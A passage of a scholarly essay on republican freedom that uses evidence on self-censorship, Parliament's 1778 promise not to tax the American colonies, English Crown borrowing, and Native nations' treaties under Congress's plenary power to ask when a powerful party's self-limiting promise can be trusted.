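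Some states have limited employers' power over workers' politics. Oregon forbids employers to hold compulsory meetings on politics and protects workers who refuse to take part. In the Scholars Strategy Network's *When Bosses Recruit Employees into Politics*, Hertel-Fernandez reports that 70 per cent of employees, including majorities in both main parties, favour protections against coercive political contact. Illinois had just passed a law similar to Oregon's when he spoke to the radio programme Marketplace for *When companies tell employees who to vote for* (2024). These laws protect workers who refuse to listen to their employer's political speech, but they would do little for a worker whose employer objected to something she had said about politics.

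### Self-censorship after a shock

Researchers find it hard to observe people not speaking. They have had more success when something suddenly made a powerful institution look more dangerous, because they can compare people's behaviour before and after. The best of these studies concern governments, so they apply to employment only by analogy.

In June 2013 newspapers published Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney counted the monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles between January 2012 and August 2014. The articles covered subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, which he chose from a list of terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. Average monthly views fell 19 per cent, from about 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards.

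Some of this drop was a general dip in traffic, since overall views of English Wikipedia fell by about 15 per cent that June. For a closer comparison, Penney set the 30 articles that people had rated most sensitive beside articles on domestic security agencies, which should worry readers less. The sensitive articles lost about a quarter of their views at once, and a slow rise in readership turned into a decline. The security articles lost 19 per cent in one version of the analysis and 7 per cent in another, and neither fall was statistically significant. The immediate effect of fear could thus be anywhere from modest to large. The Boston Marathon bombing that April may also have sent readers to articles on terrorism shortly before the disclosures, which would make the drop look bigger. The change in the longer trend is harder to attribute to other causes, although Sören Preibusch's study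 of Bing searches found that changes in behaviour faded quickly.

Penney also asked 415 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was watching. The average was 2.62, which is below the midpoint but higher than their average rating of how likely they were to get into trouble for reading about the topic. It seems that some people would avoid a topic without really expecting to be punished.

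In early 2025 American newspapers published lists of words, including "diversity" and "women", that federal agencies were using to screen research grants. There was no formal ban. *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) examines 28,081 economics working papers from January 2020 to June 2026, comparing those from American universities that relied heavily on federal research money with those from American universities that relied on it less. After the lists appeared, papers from the more dependent universities became 2.5 percentage points less likely, relative to the others, to use a flagged word in writing about gender, race or the environment. The two groups had not been diverging before 2025, and a comparison with British economists gave similar results.

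About half of this decline came from papers whose main question concerned those subjects, so economists seem to have changed what they studied as well as how they described it. The decline also appeared in papers that acknowledged no federal funding. Rohner and colleagues take this as a sign of self-censorship, because the government has no direct control over such papers. However, the effect shrank to 1.2 points and was no longer statistically significant when they classified economists by their own university instead of by the universities of the whole team.

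Researchers need to know who changed the wording before they call a change self-censorship. Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, followed 5,461 grant summaries at the US National Institutes of Health that contained flagged terms in 2024. A year later, 39.7 per cent contained none, compared with 0.08 per cent the year before. But the agency had told its officials to have such language removed before they released the money, and Xie and colleagues cannot see who made each edit. Making a grant conditional on its wording is interference by both Berlin's definition and Pettit's. Xie and colleagues contrast these edits with an episode in 2003, when members of Congress questioned grants for research on sexuality and HIV. Scientists removed words that their critics might search for, although nobody rescinded any of the grants.

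Surveys give larger numbers but are easier to doubt, since people angry about a policy may be more willing to answer questions about it. Times Higher Education reported an April 2025 poll of 760 political scientists in which a fifth said they were avoiding certain research topics. More than half were avoiding public communication such as social media, and 78 per cent of those who were not American citizens were avoiding social media. Ithaka S+R (2026) found that 20 per cent of researchers had avoided topics because of state laws and policies, rising to 29 per cent in states that restrict teaching or research on "divisive concepts". In the survey reported in Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, 43 per cent of scientists had warned students or collaborators to be careful about what they say in public.

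### Power or the chance of punishment

American intelligence agencies could already watch people's reading before June 2013, and universities had depended on federal money for decades. Penney's readers changed their behaviour only when the public learned of the surveillance, and the economists changed theirs only when there were signs that the government might use its power over grants. This suggests that self-censorship depends on the perceived chance of punishment, and that a power has little effect on what people say if nobody knows about it or expects it to be used.

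The evidence on this last point is weaker than it looks because both studies measure change. If economists at dependent universities had always been slightly more careful about offending Washington, Rohner and colleagues would subtract that habit as part of the baseline. Their method can't detect a steady effect of standing dependence, which is the effect Tacitus and Wollstonecraft describe.

To test whether employers' power affects workers apart from the risk of dismissal, we would need to compare people who see the same risk but differ in whether anyone has power over them. Montana requires employers to have good cause to dismiss most workers after probation, and neighbouring Wyoming does not. A researcher could ask workers in both states how likely they think it is that writing a political letter would get them fired, then compare only those who gave the same answer. If the Wyoming workers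 still wrote fewer letters, their employers' power would be affecting them in some way beyond the risk they perceive. But the protection itself presumably lowers workers' estimates, so the matched Montanans might be unusually timid and the matched Wyomingites unusually bold.

An experiment could test whether being at the mercy of someone's will makes people more servile than an equal risk from bad luck. Volunteers could write messages for pay, with a 5 per cent chance of losing the money. For half of them, a person who reads the messages would decide who loses, and for the other half a computer would choose at random. The risk would be the same at the start, but only the first group would have a reason to write flattering messages, because flattery cannot change the computer's choice. The first group should therefore be more servile even if people respond only to the chance of punishment.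 This gives republicans a reason to treat dependence on someone's will differently from bad luck, whatever their definition of freedom. The reason disappears if the employer is so reliable that pleasing him makes no difference.

How people speak is therefore a poor test of whether someone dominates them. Pettit calls the connection between domination and fear contingent. A dominated worker may be brave and write the letter anyway, and a tenured professor may say nothing controversial in thirty years. Rohner and colleagues found no strong evidence that junior and senior economists responded differently, although senior ones are usually much harder to dismiss. Some senior economists may have worried about their students or universities, or disliked trouble.

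An employer who convinced his staff that nobody would ever lose a job over politics might end most of the self-censorship in his firm. But he would still have the power to dismiss them, and whoever bought the firm could withdraw his assurance.

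## Britain's promise not to tax the American colonies

A legislature can write a promise into law, which makes it look firmer than an employer's assurance to his staff. In March 1778, nearly three years into a war that had grown out of its attempts to tax the American colonies, the British Parliament passed an Act promising not to tax them for revenue again. The colonists, who had already declared independence, turned it down. If they had accepted, they would have been relying on an Act that Parliament could repeal whenever it liked.

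### Light taxes and an unlimited claim

The taxes had never been heavy. Under the Stamp Act of 1765, excerpted in the Constitution Society's *George III*, a colonist paid threepence on each sheet of an ordinary court pleading, and the money was to help pay for the colonies' defence. R. R. Palmer, in *The Age of the Democratic Revolution* (1959), estimated that in 1765 the British paid about 26 shillings a head in taxes and the people of Massachusetts about one shilling. The colonists nevertheless boycotted British goods and frightened the stamp distributors into resigning.

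Parliament repealed the Stamp Act within a year but still claimed the right to tax the colonies. According to Our American Revolution's *The Declaratory Act*, George III approved the repeal on 18 March 1766 along with the Declaratory Act, in which Parliament asserted its power to make laws binding the colonies "in all cases whatsoever". A second clause, which Constitution Society's *The Declaratory Act* prints in full, voided any colonial resolution that denied or questioned this power, so the colonists had no lawful way to dispute Parliament's right to impose another tax.

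The ministers who accepted the Declaratory Act in 1766 probably meant no harm by it. Richard Price, a Dissenting clergyman in London and one of the colonists' best-known British defenders, agrees with the radical politician John Wilkes in *Two Tracts on Civil Liberty* (1778) that they had to accept it to get the Stamp Act repealed. Price is sure that they and their ally Edmund Burke would never have acted on it. Burke thought that a wise legislature follows public inclination, and that one which forces it has only a precarious authority, whatever its rights. On that view, the colonists needed sensible ministers more than a change in the law. But Burke's friends held office for only about a year, and in 1767 their successors put duties on tea, glass, paper, paint and lead.

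Parliament later dropped all these duties except the one on tea, threepence a pound, which it kept largely to assert its right to tax the colonies. In 1773 it cut the other charges on the East India Company's tea, so that colonists could buy it more cheaply than before, even with the duty included. That December, protesters in Boston threw the tea into the harbour.

The chemist and minister Joseph Priestley had already explained why a small duty might matter so much. In *The Present State of Liberty in Great Britain and Her Colonies* (1769), published under the name "An Englishman", he argues that if Parliament has the power to make the colonists pay one penny, it also has the power to take their last penny. A colonist who has paid the penny keeps the rest of his money only because Parliament has not asked for it. Price explains why in *Observations on the Nature of Civil Liberty* (1776).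 The colonists could not be allowed to judge how far Parliament's authority over their property extended, because that would end the authority. So if any part of their property was at Parliament's discretion, all of it was.

This is a good argument about Parliament's legal claim but a weaker one about its power, since a government that can collect a penny may be unable to collect a pound. Parliament had failed to collect even the stamp duty, and it repealed the Stamp Act partly because the colonial boycott hurt British merchants. The colonists therefore had a rough external check on Parliament in 1766, despite the Declaratory Act. Price concedes as much when he writes that one country can govern another only by military force. Pettit defines domination in terms of actual power, and by that definition it was clearest in Massachusetts after 1774, when Parliament had altered the colony's constitution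 and sent troops to enforce the change.

### A people under a master

Price distinguishes a free government from "a government under which freedom is enjoyed". He says people may enjoy liberty under a despot who happens to be mild, but only as an indulgence. He compares communities with individuals, who are not free under the power of masters "however equitably and kindly they may be treated". Price makes the kind-master argument two centuries before Pettit, but applies it to a whole people instead of a slave.

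Price thought that a people could be worse off under another country than under a despot of their own. The ruling country's citizens never see the suffering they cause, and they benefit because every tax the colony pays spares them one. They also share the disgrace among so many that nobody feels it much. A line of despots may produce a good one now and then, but "bodies of men continue the same". A colony's own assembly does not solve this problem if the ruling country can overrule it. With Massachusetts in mind, Price predicted that colonists would ignore the ruling country's unpopular laws, and that it would respond by taking control of the governor's and judges' pay, then of the juries, and finally of public meetings.

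British writers answered complaints about representation by pointing out that most people in Britain could not vote either, and that growing towns such as Manchester sent no members to Parliament. Price admits that this made Britain less free, but he thinks that the different classes in one kingdom share the same concerns, so that what Parliament does to one part affects the rest. Members who taxed a Manchester weaver's beer also taxed their own, but they could lower taxes at home by taxing Boston's tea. This contrast fits Pettit's tough-luck test for state power, which is whether people who lose a decision can reasonably put it down to bad luck and not to a hostile will. The Boston merchant could hardly do so. The weaver might sometimes, though with less reason than Price suggests, since his interests and those of the landowners in Parliament were often opposed too.

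The most important reply to Price rejected his idea of liberty. It came from John Lind, a lawyer who wrote in support of the government and a friend of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism. Lind's *Three letters to Dr. Price* (1776) uses Bentham's definition of liberty as nothing more than the absence of coercion. By this definition, every law takes away some liberty, whoever makes it. A tax voted by the Massachusetts assembly coerces the taxpayer exactly as much as the same tax voted in London, and a colonist whom nobody taxes has lost no liberty through the Declaratory Act.

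Skinner (2025), in *The New View Affirmed*, a chapter of *Liberty as Independence*, treats Lind and another lawyer, Richard Hey, as the first to turn this definition against Price. Many others followed, including the Methodist leader John Wesley. One of their objections was that Price confuses being unfree with lacking security for the liberty one has. Another was that he misuses the word "slavery", because a slave is also someone else's property, and being owned is the chief horror of slavery.

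The second objection is right about the word. Lydia, whom John Mann shot without legal consequences, was in a far worse position than a merchant who paid threepence on his tea, and many colonists who complained of enslavement owned slaves. But Price could drop the word and keep most of his argument. He also anticipated the objection about security, or at least did not retreat from it. In the *Two Tracts* he writes that to be free, a citizen or a community must have security for their liberty as well as the liberty itself. They have that security "when there exists no power that can take it away". He compares this with virtue, since we call people virtuous for the settled character that produces their good actions and not for the actions alone.

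The comparison is helpful, but it does not refute Lind. He could say that we have different words for a good action and a good character, and should do the same with liberty and security. Both men could then agree that the colonists had wanted security. Their disagreement about the word matters less here than the practical question of how much security a promise from Parliament could provide.

### What Parliament offered in 1778

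A British army surrendered at Saratoga in October 1777, and France moved toward an alliance with the Americans. In February 1778 the ministry issued its *Draft of a bill for declaring the intentions of the Parliament*. The draft's full title refers to "the exercise of the right of imposing taxes", and a promise about exercising a right leaves the right in place. Parliament gave the final version a more soothing title. The Gazette's notice of the royal assent listed it as an Act "for removing all Doubts and Apprehensions concerning Taxation".

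The Act, as reprinted in Mother Bedford's *Historical Documents*, begins by calling the declaration "expedient", then states that the King and Parliament "will not impose" any duty, tax or assessment to raise revenue in the colonies. Parliament reserved the power to levy duties that regulated trade, but any money they raised would go to the colony that paid them. Parliament also repealed the duty on tea, but it did not admit that it lacked the right to tax, and it left the Declaratory Act in force. A companion Act sent commissioners to negotiate, but Parliament had to confirm most of what they agreed before it took effect.

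Congress refused to negotiate with the commissioners unless Britain first withdrew its forces or recognised American independence. In June it told them that it would consider terms suited to independent nations. France had signed its treaties with the Americans in February, and Congress had ratified them in May.

The colonists' refusal is weak evidence that the promise itself was defective, because they had a better offer by then. Price thought that Britain could have kept the colonies "without bloodshed or trouble" if it had repealed the offending Acts in time, but by April 1778 he believed it was too late. The demands of 1774 partly support him. The first Continental Congress claimed that only the colonies' own assemblies could tax them, but its petition to the King mainly asked for a return to the position of 1763. Parliament's power had been no better controlled then, and the colonists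 had lived under it fairly contentedly because Parliament seldom used it. A liberal can say that they had objected to interference all along, while a republican can say that they were already dominated in 1763 and realised it only after the Stamp Act.

Parliament seems to have kept its promise in the colonies that remained British, but the promise covered only taxes. In 1837, the elected assembly of Lower Canada (now part of Quebec) was refusing to vote money for officials' salaries, and the House of Commons resolved that the governor could pay them from the province's revenue anyway. A rebellion followed, and in 1838 Parliament suspended the assembly. Neither measure broke the promise, because neither imposed a new tax for revenue. Price had warned that a free constitution gives a community no liberty if another state can suspend it at its discretion.

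### Whether a ruler can bind itself

Hobbes stated the general problem in *Leviathan*. A sovereign who can make and repeal laws can free himself from any law that troubles him, and so was free of it already. "He that can bind can release," Hobbes writes, so a person bound only to himself is not bound. Hobbes was content with this because he thought a state needs a ruler whom nobody can overrule. His reasoning is surprisingly close to the republican argument about slaves, because he judges the sovereign's position by what the sovereign could do, whether or not he has done it. Pettit applies much the same reasoning to a master who restrains himself out of conscience.

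By this argument, a well-meaning ruler could make his subjects secure only by giving up his position. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster found another way in the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering toward them, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tighten the ropes if he signals to be untied. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster calls this precommitment, and he requires that it start some causal process in the outside world, so a purely mental resolution does not qualify. The plan works because the crew will obey the earlier order and ignore the later one. This is consistent with Hobbes's premise, since Ulysses depends on other people to hold him.

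Elster later doubted how well the Ulysses story fitted politics. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he argues that constitution-makers mostly bind other people, such as their opponents and later generations. The Act of 1778 was an attempt to do this, since the members who voted for it would soon lose their seats or die, and the colonists would have to trust their successors. Nobody could hold Parliament to the Act as the crew had held Ulysses to his order, because British courts did not overrule Acts of Parliament and every later Parliament had the same powers as the one that made the promise. The jurist A. V. Dicey argued in *Law of the Constitution* (1885) that Parliament could repeal the Act like any other law, though doing so would be very unwise. Parliament repealed it in 1973 while clearing out obsolete statutes.

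The American legal theorist Stephen Holmes answers Hobbes differently. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988) he argues that constitutional rules create power as well as restrict it, just as the rules of chess make it possible to play chess. A crowd cannot pass a law until rules settle who may vote and how to count the votes, so an assembly cannot discard all its rules and remain an assembly. In later work on Jean Bodin, the sixteenth-century theorist of sovereignty, he adds that a king can gain strength by accepting limits. For example, people will lend to a king who cannot easily cheat them.

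Holmes explains well why a ruler might want to be bound, which Hobbes makes hard to understand. Holmes's argument is less helpful to the colonists, because the rules that made Parliament a legislature governed how it voted, and it could have taxed Boston without breaking any of them.

Ireland shows how far a legislature can go in renouncing its powers. In 1720 Parliament had passed an Act declaring its right to legislate for Ireland, and in 1782 it repealed the Act under pressure from armed volunteers. The Irish politician Henry Flood objected that repeal was not enough, because Parliament might still believe it had the right and assert it again. In 1783 Parliament passed an Act acknowledging the Irish people's right to be governed only by their own parliament and declaring that nobody should question that right again. The Americans had received no such admission in 1778. The arrangement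 lasted until 1801, when a union abolished the Irish parliament without anyone having repealed the 1783 Act. The British government had secured the union in Dublin with peerages, offices and money.

### Lenders to the English Crown

A century before the American dispute, English lenders had faced a similar difficulty with their kings. Charles I forced his wealthier subjects to lend him money, and Charles II stopped repaying his bankers in 1672. Ordinary creditors could do little about either. James II fled in 1688, and over the next year Parliament gave the throne to William and Mary on terms that forbade the Crown to raise taxes or suspend laws without Parliament's consent.

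In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), the economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast argue that this settlement made the Crown's promises believable. The king could no longer change the terms of a loan without the consent of Parliament, where lenders had many allies. He also needed Parliament every year because it controlled his income. Judges became harder to dismiss, especially after 1701. The removal of two kings in forty years also suggested that a third might lose his throne if he ignored the terms.

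The public debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or from 2 or 3 per cent of national income to about 40 per cent. The government paid about 14 per cent interest on long-term loans in 1693 and about 3 per cent by the 1730s. As Holmes would expect, people who had been unwilling to lend the Crown much lent it far more once the king had less power over his creditors.

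Economic historians have raised several objections. Gregory Clark, in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996), found that the settlement had no visible effect on returns on land and other private assets between 1540 and 1800, which suggests that owners had felt nearly as secure before it. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh, in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006), point out that government borrowing stayed expensive for decades after 1688 and that interest rates moved with wars. David Stasavage, in *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State* (2003), argues that lenders trusted the government more under the Whigs, who had closer ties to them, than under the Tories. War with France would also have increased borrowing under almost any constitution.

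These objections weaken the claim that the settlement quickly made credit cheap. The 14 per cent rate came four years after the settlement, and rates took about forty more years to fall. The objections do less to weaken the narrower claim that the Crown could no longer cancel its debts by its own decision. Stasavage's argument makes that claim more precise, because it implies that lenders were safe only to the extent that their own side could stop a default.

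Nobody placed a similar check on Parliament, which came out of the settlement stronger than before. That suited English lenders, who had friends in Parliament. The Boston merchant had no friends there, and the same Parliament that protected the lenders from the king now claimed the power to bind the merchant in all cases.

### Four questions to ask of a promise

Comparing the lenders with the colonists suggests four questions to ask whenever a powerful party limits itself.

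| | Parliament's promise of 1778 | The Crown's promises to lenders after 1689 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can revoke it? | Parliament, by an ordinary vote | The king, but only with Parliament's agreement |
| Who can enforce it? | No court or other body in Britain | Parliament, through its control of taxes |
| Can the weaker party set enforcement in motion? | No, except by resisting | Yes, through allies in Parliament and by refusing to lend again |
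| What does breach cost? | Perhaps another rebellion | Dearer loans, and possibly the throne |

A promise can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others. Under coverture, the courts would make a husband pay for his wife's necessaries, but only the shopkeeper could bring the claim, not the wife. Mill's protest against his own marital powers did badly on all four criteria. Companies that publish limits on their own conduct but keep the right to edit them do badly on the first, whatever they do about the others.

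Liberals and republicans will give the answers different weights. If breaking the promise would badly harm the stronger party, it will probably keep its word, and a liberal such as Carter may ask for little more. Parliament's record on colonial taxes after 1778 supports him, since the memory of losing America was apparently enough to make it keep its promise. A republican can also count the threat of such harm as an external check, if someone else can impose it. But the threat can weaken without anyone's consent, as memories fade or the weaker party loses its allies, and the weaker party can do little about this unless it can also call on someone to enforce the promise.

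The colonists could have escaped their dependence in several ways. Price proposed a senate of delegates from every part of the empire that would handle only common concerns, while each colony kept control of its own laws and taxes. Adam Smith suggested in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that the colonies should elect members of Parliament in proportion to the taxes they paid. Under Smith's plan, the other members could still have outvoted the colonies' members on every tax, whereas Price's senate would have had no authority over colonial taxes.

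The colonies eventually became independent, and in the peace treaty of 1783 the King gave up all claim to govern them. This was also a promise, but Hobbes's argument does not apply to it, because the King made it to someone else. The Americans could hold him to it because they had an army, a French alliance and an ocean between them and Britain. Native nations that made treaties with the new republic had much less power to enforce them.

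## Native nations under the power of the United States Congress

Native nations could sometimes get an American court to consider their treaties with the United States, whereas the colonists could not take Parliament's promise of 1778 to any court. This difference matters a great deal to republicans. In Pettit's view, a powerful state need not dominate people who can challenge its decisions and get some of them changed, which he calls contestation. The Native nations are a hard test of this view because the government they challenged was far stronger than they were and also ran the courts.

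### Ward and guardian

In the late 1820s Georgia began passing laws to abolish the Cherokee government and take land that the United States had guaranteed to the Cherokees by treaty. The Cherokees asked the Supreme Court to stop the state. Chief Justice John Marshall, in *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), wrote that he could scarcely imagine a case more likely to excite a court's sympathies. He agreed that the Cherokees were a state, able to govern themselves and make treaties. The Constitution allowed foreign states to sue Georgia in the Supreme Court, but he decided that tribes were not foreign. He called them "domestic dependent nations", whose relation to the United States "resembles that of a ward to his guardian", and who "rely upon its kindness and its power". If they had suffered wrongs and had worse to fear, he wrote, "this is not the tribunal which can redress the past or prevent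 the future".

Justice Henry Baldwin agreed with the result. He relied on the Treaty of Hopewell (1785), which gave Congress the right to manage all the Cherokees' affairs as it thought proper, and he did not mind whether people called the agreement a treaty or "an indenture of servitude". The same treaty let the Cherokees send a deputy to Congress whenever they wished, so that they would have confidence in American justice.

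Marshall's comparison of the Cherokees to a ward leaves out the court that supervises an ordinary guardian and can make him account for his ward's money or replace him. The Cherokees had no such court to complain to, so their only protection was the government's compassion. Hume thought compassion was the only check on how people treat powerless creatures, and he remarked that Europeans were tempted to put the Indians in that class.

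### A victory in court

A missionary from Vermont, Samuel Worcester, soon brought the Court a case it could hear. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *The Cherokee Nation Cases (1831-1832)*, Georgia required white people living in Cherokee territory to get a licence and swear to support the state's laws. Eleven missionaries refused, and a Georgia court sentenced them to hard labour. The governor offered to pardon anyone who took the oath, but Worcester and his colleague Elizur Butler would not take it. Worcester was appealing against his own conviction, so the Court could not turn him away as it had the Cherokees. In 1832 it ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory and ordered the state to release both men. Georgia ignored the order, as DocsTeach's *Worcester v. Georgia* recounts, and President Andrew Jackson did not intervene.

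According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia*, Jackson told General John Coffee that the decision "has fell still born" and that the Court could not make Georgia yield. His own words are more useful than the line often attributed to him, that Marshall had made his decision and could now enforce it, because they accurately describe the Court's weakness.

A dispute over tariffs led to the missionaries' release. South Carolina declared that federal tariffs had no force within its borders, and Jackson wanted Congress to give him the power to collect them. HistoryNet reports that, to win its support, he promised to enforce any Supreme Court decision against a state, so he could no longer ignore Worcester's case. Georgia repealed the licence law, and the missionaries accepted a pardon in 1833, after seventeen months in prison. Teaching American History's *Worcester v. Georgia*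 credits this compromise to Martin Van Buren, Jackson's vice president-elect.

The Cherokees gained nothing from this bargain. In 1835 a dissident faction signed a treaty at New Echota that gave up their land in the East. The Cherokee government rejected the treaty and thousands of Cherokees petitioned against it, but the Senate ratified it by a single vote. In 1838 the army rounded up almost all the Cherokees and marched them to what is now Oklahoma. The usual estimate is that about 4,000 people died.

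The Court's inability to enforce its ruling was only part of the problem. It had ruled against Georgia on the ground that dealings with the Cherokees belonged to the federal government, which then removed them. If Georgia had obeyed, fewer Cherokees might have despaired and signed the treaty, but the whole nation would still have been exposed to the power of Congress and the president.

### The three-quarters clause

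In 1867 the Kiowas and Comanches signed a treaty at Medicine Lodge, Kansas, under which no part of their common reservation could be sold without the signatures of three-quarters of the adult men living there. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) that Congress could override this requirement.

In 1892 federal commissioners collected 456 signatures from the Kiowas, Comanches and Apaches on an agreement to break up their reservation. Each member would receive a plot, and the government would buy the surplus for $2 million. The surplus included about 2.15 million acres fit for farming and grazing, so the price was roughly 93 cents an acre for that land. The government's agent certified that the tribes had 562 adult men, so 456 signatures were enough. The agreement also gave land to several named "friends" of the Indians, including the agent.

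The tribes soon protested that the interpreters had deceived them, later specifying that the interpreters had promised $2.50 an acre. They also said that too few men had signed. In 1899 the Secretary of the Interior told the Senate that, according to a payment roll from early 1893, the agreement was 23 signatures short if adulthood began at 21 and 87 short if it began at 18. That October, a council of 571 men asked Congress not to proceed, explaining that crops were unreliable in their climate and that they needed grazing land for cattle. Congress ratified the agreement in June 1900, in a section of a bill whose title mentioned only a reservation in Idaho.

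Congress had listened to some extent, adding 480,000 acres of common grazing land and removing the gift to the agent. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued in June 1901. While his appeal was pending, the president opened the surplus land to settlers, who had been there for seventeen months when the Supreme Court ruled.

Justice Edward White wrote that the Court did not need to consider the alleged fraud or the missing signatures, because these were matters for Congress alone. He reasoned that if the three-quarters clause were binding, Congress would be unable to act in an emergency for the Indians' own "care and protection". He held that Congress had "plenary", or complete, authority over tribes, including the power to break treaties. He presumed that Congress had acted "in perfect good faith", called the sale "a mere change in the form of investment", and said that anyone injured should appeal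 to Congress.

The Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (2025) notes that the Court drew on Marshall's image of the ward. White also quoted an 1886 opinion that attributed the tribes' weakness largely to the federal government's own dealings with them. From that weakness, according to the opinion, "there arises the duty of protection, and with it the power". By this reasoning, a government that weakens a people gains authority over it. Other defenders of the strong had offered goodwill as a reason to trust them, but White made goodwill a legal presumption, so Lone Wolf could not even try to show that it was missing.

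Plains Humanities reports that the ruling led to a rush of similar divisions elsewhere. Between 1887 and 1934, Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres to about 48 million.

### Recent rulings

The Court has never overturned *Lone Wolf*, though EBSCO's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* notes that later rulings have limited it, particularly on property. The most important of these is *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980), in which the Court refused to presume that Congress had acted in good faith when it took the Black Hills in 1877. The Court upheld an award of about $100 million, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land. Under these rulings, Congress can still take treaty land but may have to pay for it.

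In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole man whom Oklahoma had convicted of sex crimes against a child, argued that the state had no right to try him. Under federal law, federal courts rather than state courts try Native Americans for serious crimes committed on a reservation, and McGirt had committed his crimes on land that the United States promised to the Creeks when it moved them west. Oklahoma replied that the Creek reservation no longer existed. By five votes to four, the Court found that Congress had broken many promises to the Creeks but had never passed a law ending the reservation, which includes most of Tulsa. Justice Neil Gorsuch cited *Lone Wolf* and accepted that Congress could end the reservation, but said it had to do so explicitly. Oklahoma's courts then recognized several other reservations, which together cover most of the eastern half of the state.

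Amy Coney Barrett replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg on the Court a few months later. In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), again by five to four, the Court let Oklahoma prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on reservations. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that reservations are part of the state around them, and that the Court had long ago moved away from Marshall's view in Worcester's case. The four remaining members of the *McGirt* majority dissented.

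The tribes did better in *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023). Texas and several foster and adoptive parents had challenged the Indian Child Welfare Act of 1978, which Congress passed because agencies were taking very large numbers of Native children from their families. The Act gives tribes a say in custody cases and favours placing children with relatives or other Native families. Seven justices upheld it, and Barrett's opinion relied on Congress's plenary power, the same doctrine that had let Congress open the Kiowas' land to settlers.

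A week later, in *Arizona v. Navajo Nation*, the Court ruled five to four that an 1868 treaty did not oblige the United States to take active steps to secure water for the Navajo reservation, and left the matter to Congress and the president. Tribes won by the same margin in *Becerra v. San Carlos Apache Tribe* (2024), which required the government to reimburse more of the costs of health programmes that tribes run under contract. In 2025 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to extend *McGirt* to state income tax, ruling against a Creek citizen who lived and worked on the reservation.

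### Three powers a state must not have

Pettit identifies three powers that would allow a state to dominate its citizens, and proposes a check on each of them.

Corralling power is the power to force people to live under a state or to stop them leaving. Pettit thinks that a constitutional right to leave mostly solves this problem. Everybody now has to live under some state, he says, and only an invading state can be accused of forcing people in. The Native nations can accuse the United States of that. Courts have helped them with the right to leave. In 1879 the army arrested Standing Bear, a Ponca chief, for leaving Indian Territory to bury his son in his homeland. A federal judge released him, ruling that an Indian was a "person" who could apply for habeas corpus, the remedy that later freed Emily Jackson. Individual Cherokees can leave the United States today, but the Cherokees as a nation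 cannot take their land out of it.

Discriminatory power is the power to treat like cases differently. Pettit would prevent this with general and stable laws, applied uniformly by independent judges. The Act of 1900 was not a general law, since it disposed of the land of three named tribes, and no member of Congress stood to lose any land by it. But requiring strictly general laws would also do away with treaties, reservations and the Indian Child Welfare Act of 1978. Some of the challengers in *Brackeen* argued that the Indian Child Welfare Act discriminated by race, and the Court left the question open because none of them had standing to raise it. The difference between the two acts is that the tribes wanted the Indian Child Welfare Act and protested against the Act of 1900. Pettit's rules for good laws do not cover the consent of the people a law singles out, so they need an addition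 on this point.

Discretionary power is a government's power to impose whatever general laws it likes. Pettit's first check on it is selectional control, which means choosing legislators and scrutinizing other appointments. His second is contestation in the courts, the media and the streets. He compares the two to writing and editing, since voters help decide who drafts the laws and objectors can send a draft back.

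Few Kiowas had either check in 1900. Congress made all Native Americans citizens only in 1924, without asking whether they wanted it, and some states kept them from voting until 1948 or later. They can now vote, but they make up only 1 to 3 per cent of the population, depending on how one counts people of mixed ancestry. The Cherokee Nation named a delegate to Congress in 2019, relying on a clause in the treaty of New Echota. The House held a hearing on her claim in 2022 but did not seat her, and a delegate could not have voted on the final passage of bills.

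Kolodny requires less of elections than Pettit does. He says two people have equal influence if their votes would be equally likely to decide the result, assuming every pattern of other votes is equally likely. He admits that this assumption is unrealistic, and that a permanent minority could have equal influence yet get almost nothing. A Kiowa voter today is in that position, so most of her protection has to come from contestation.

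### Could the Kiowas call it bad luck?

Pettit illustrates his tough-luck test with a person who learns that the state will build a prison near their home. The state passes the test if citizens share equally in an adequate system of control over it and that system would have chosen the same site had no official been hostile or indifferent to the person. The state can pass even if some officials were hostile, and the person can keep protesting.

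The Act of 1900 does better on this test than one might expect. Congress was opening reservations all over the West, so it was not acting out of special spite toward the Kiowas. A House committee heard their delegates, and the final terms were better than those of the agreement. A congressman could have told Lone Wolf that farmers wanted land, that most voters sided with the farmers, and that every minority loses sometimes. But most Kiowas could not vote, and the one procedure that gave them some control would have prevented the sale if it had operated properly, because the commissioners were at least 23 signatures short.

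White's opinion illustrates a weakness in the tough-luck test. On his reading, the three-quarters clause had never bound Congress, so the system had worked as it should. If the stronger side can decide what counts as proper procedure, everything it does will pass the test. Pettit guards against this by first requiring an adequate system of control, but then we can't use the test to judge whether a system is adequate.

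### The people as a master

Pettit relies on the people to control the state, and in the last resort to resist it. Simpson argues that this makes Pettit's idea of freedom impossible. Nobody can resist a modern state alone, so the power to resist must belong to people who could act together. But if people have a power whenever they could act together, then any group of your neighbours has the power to gang up on you.

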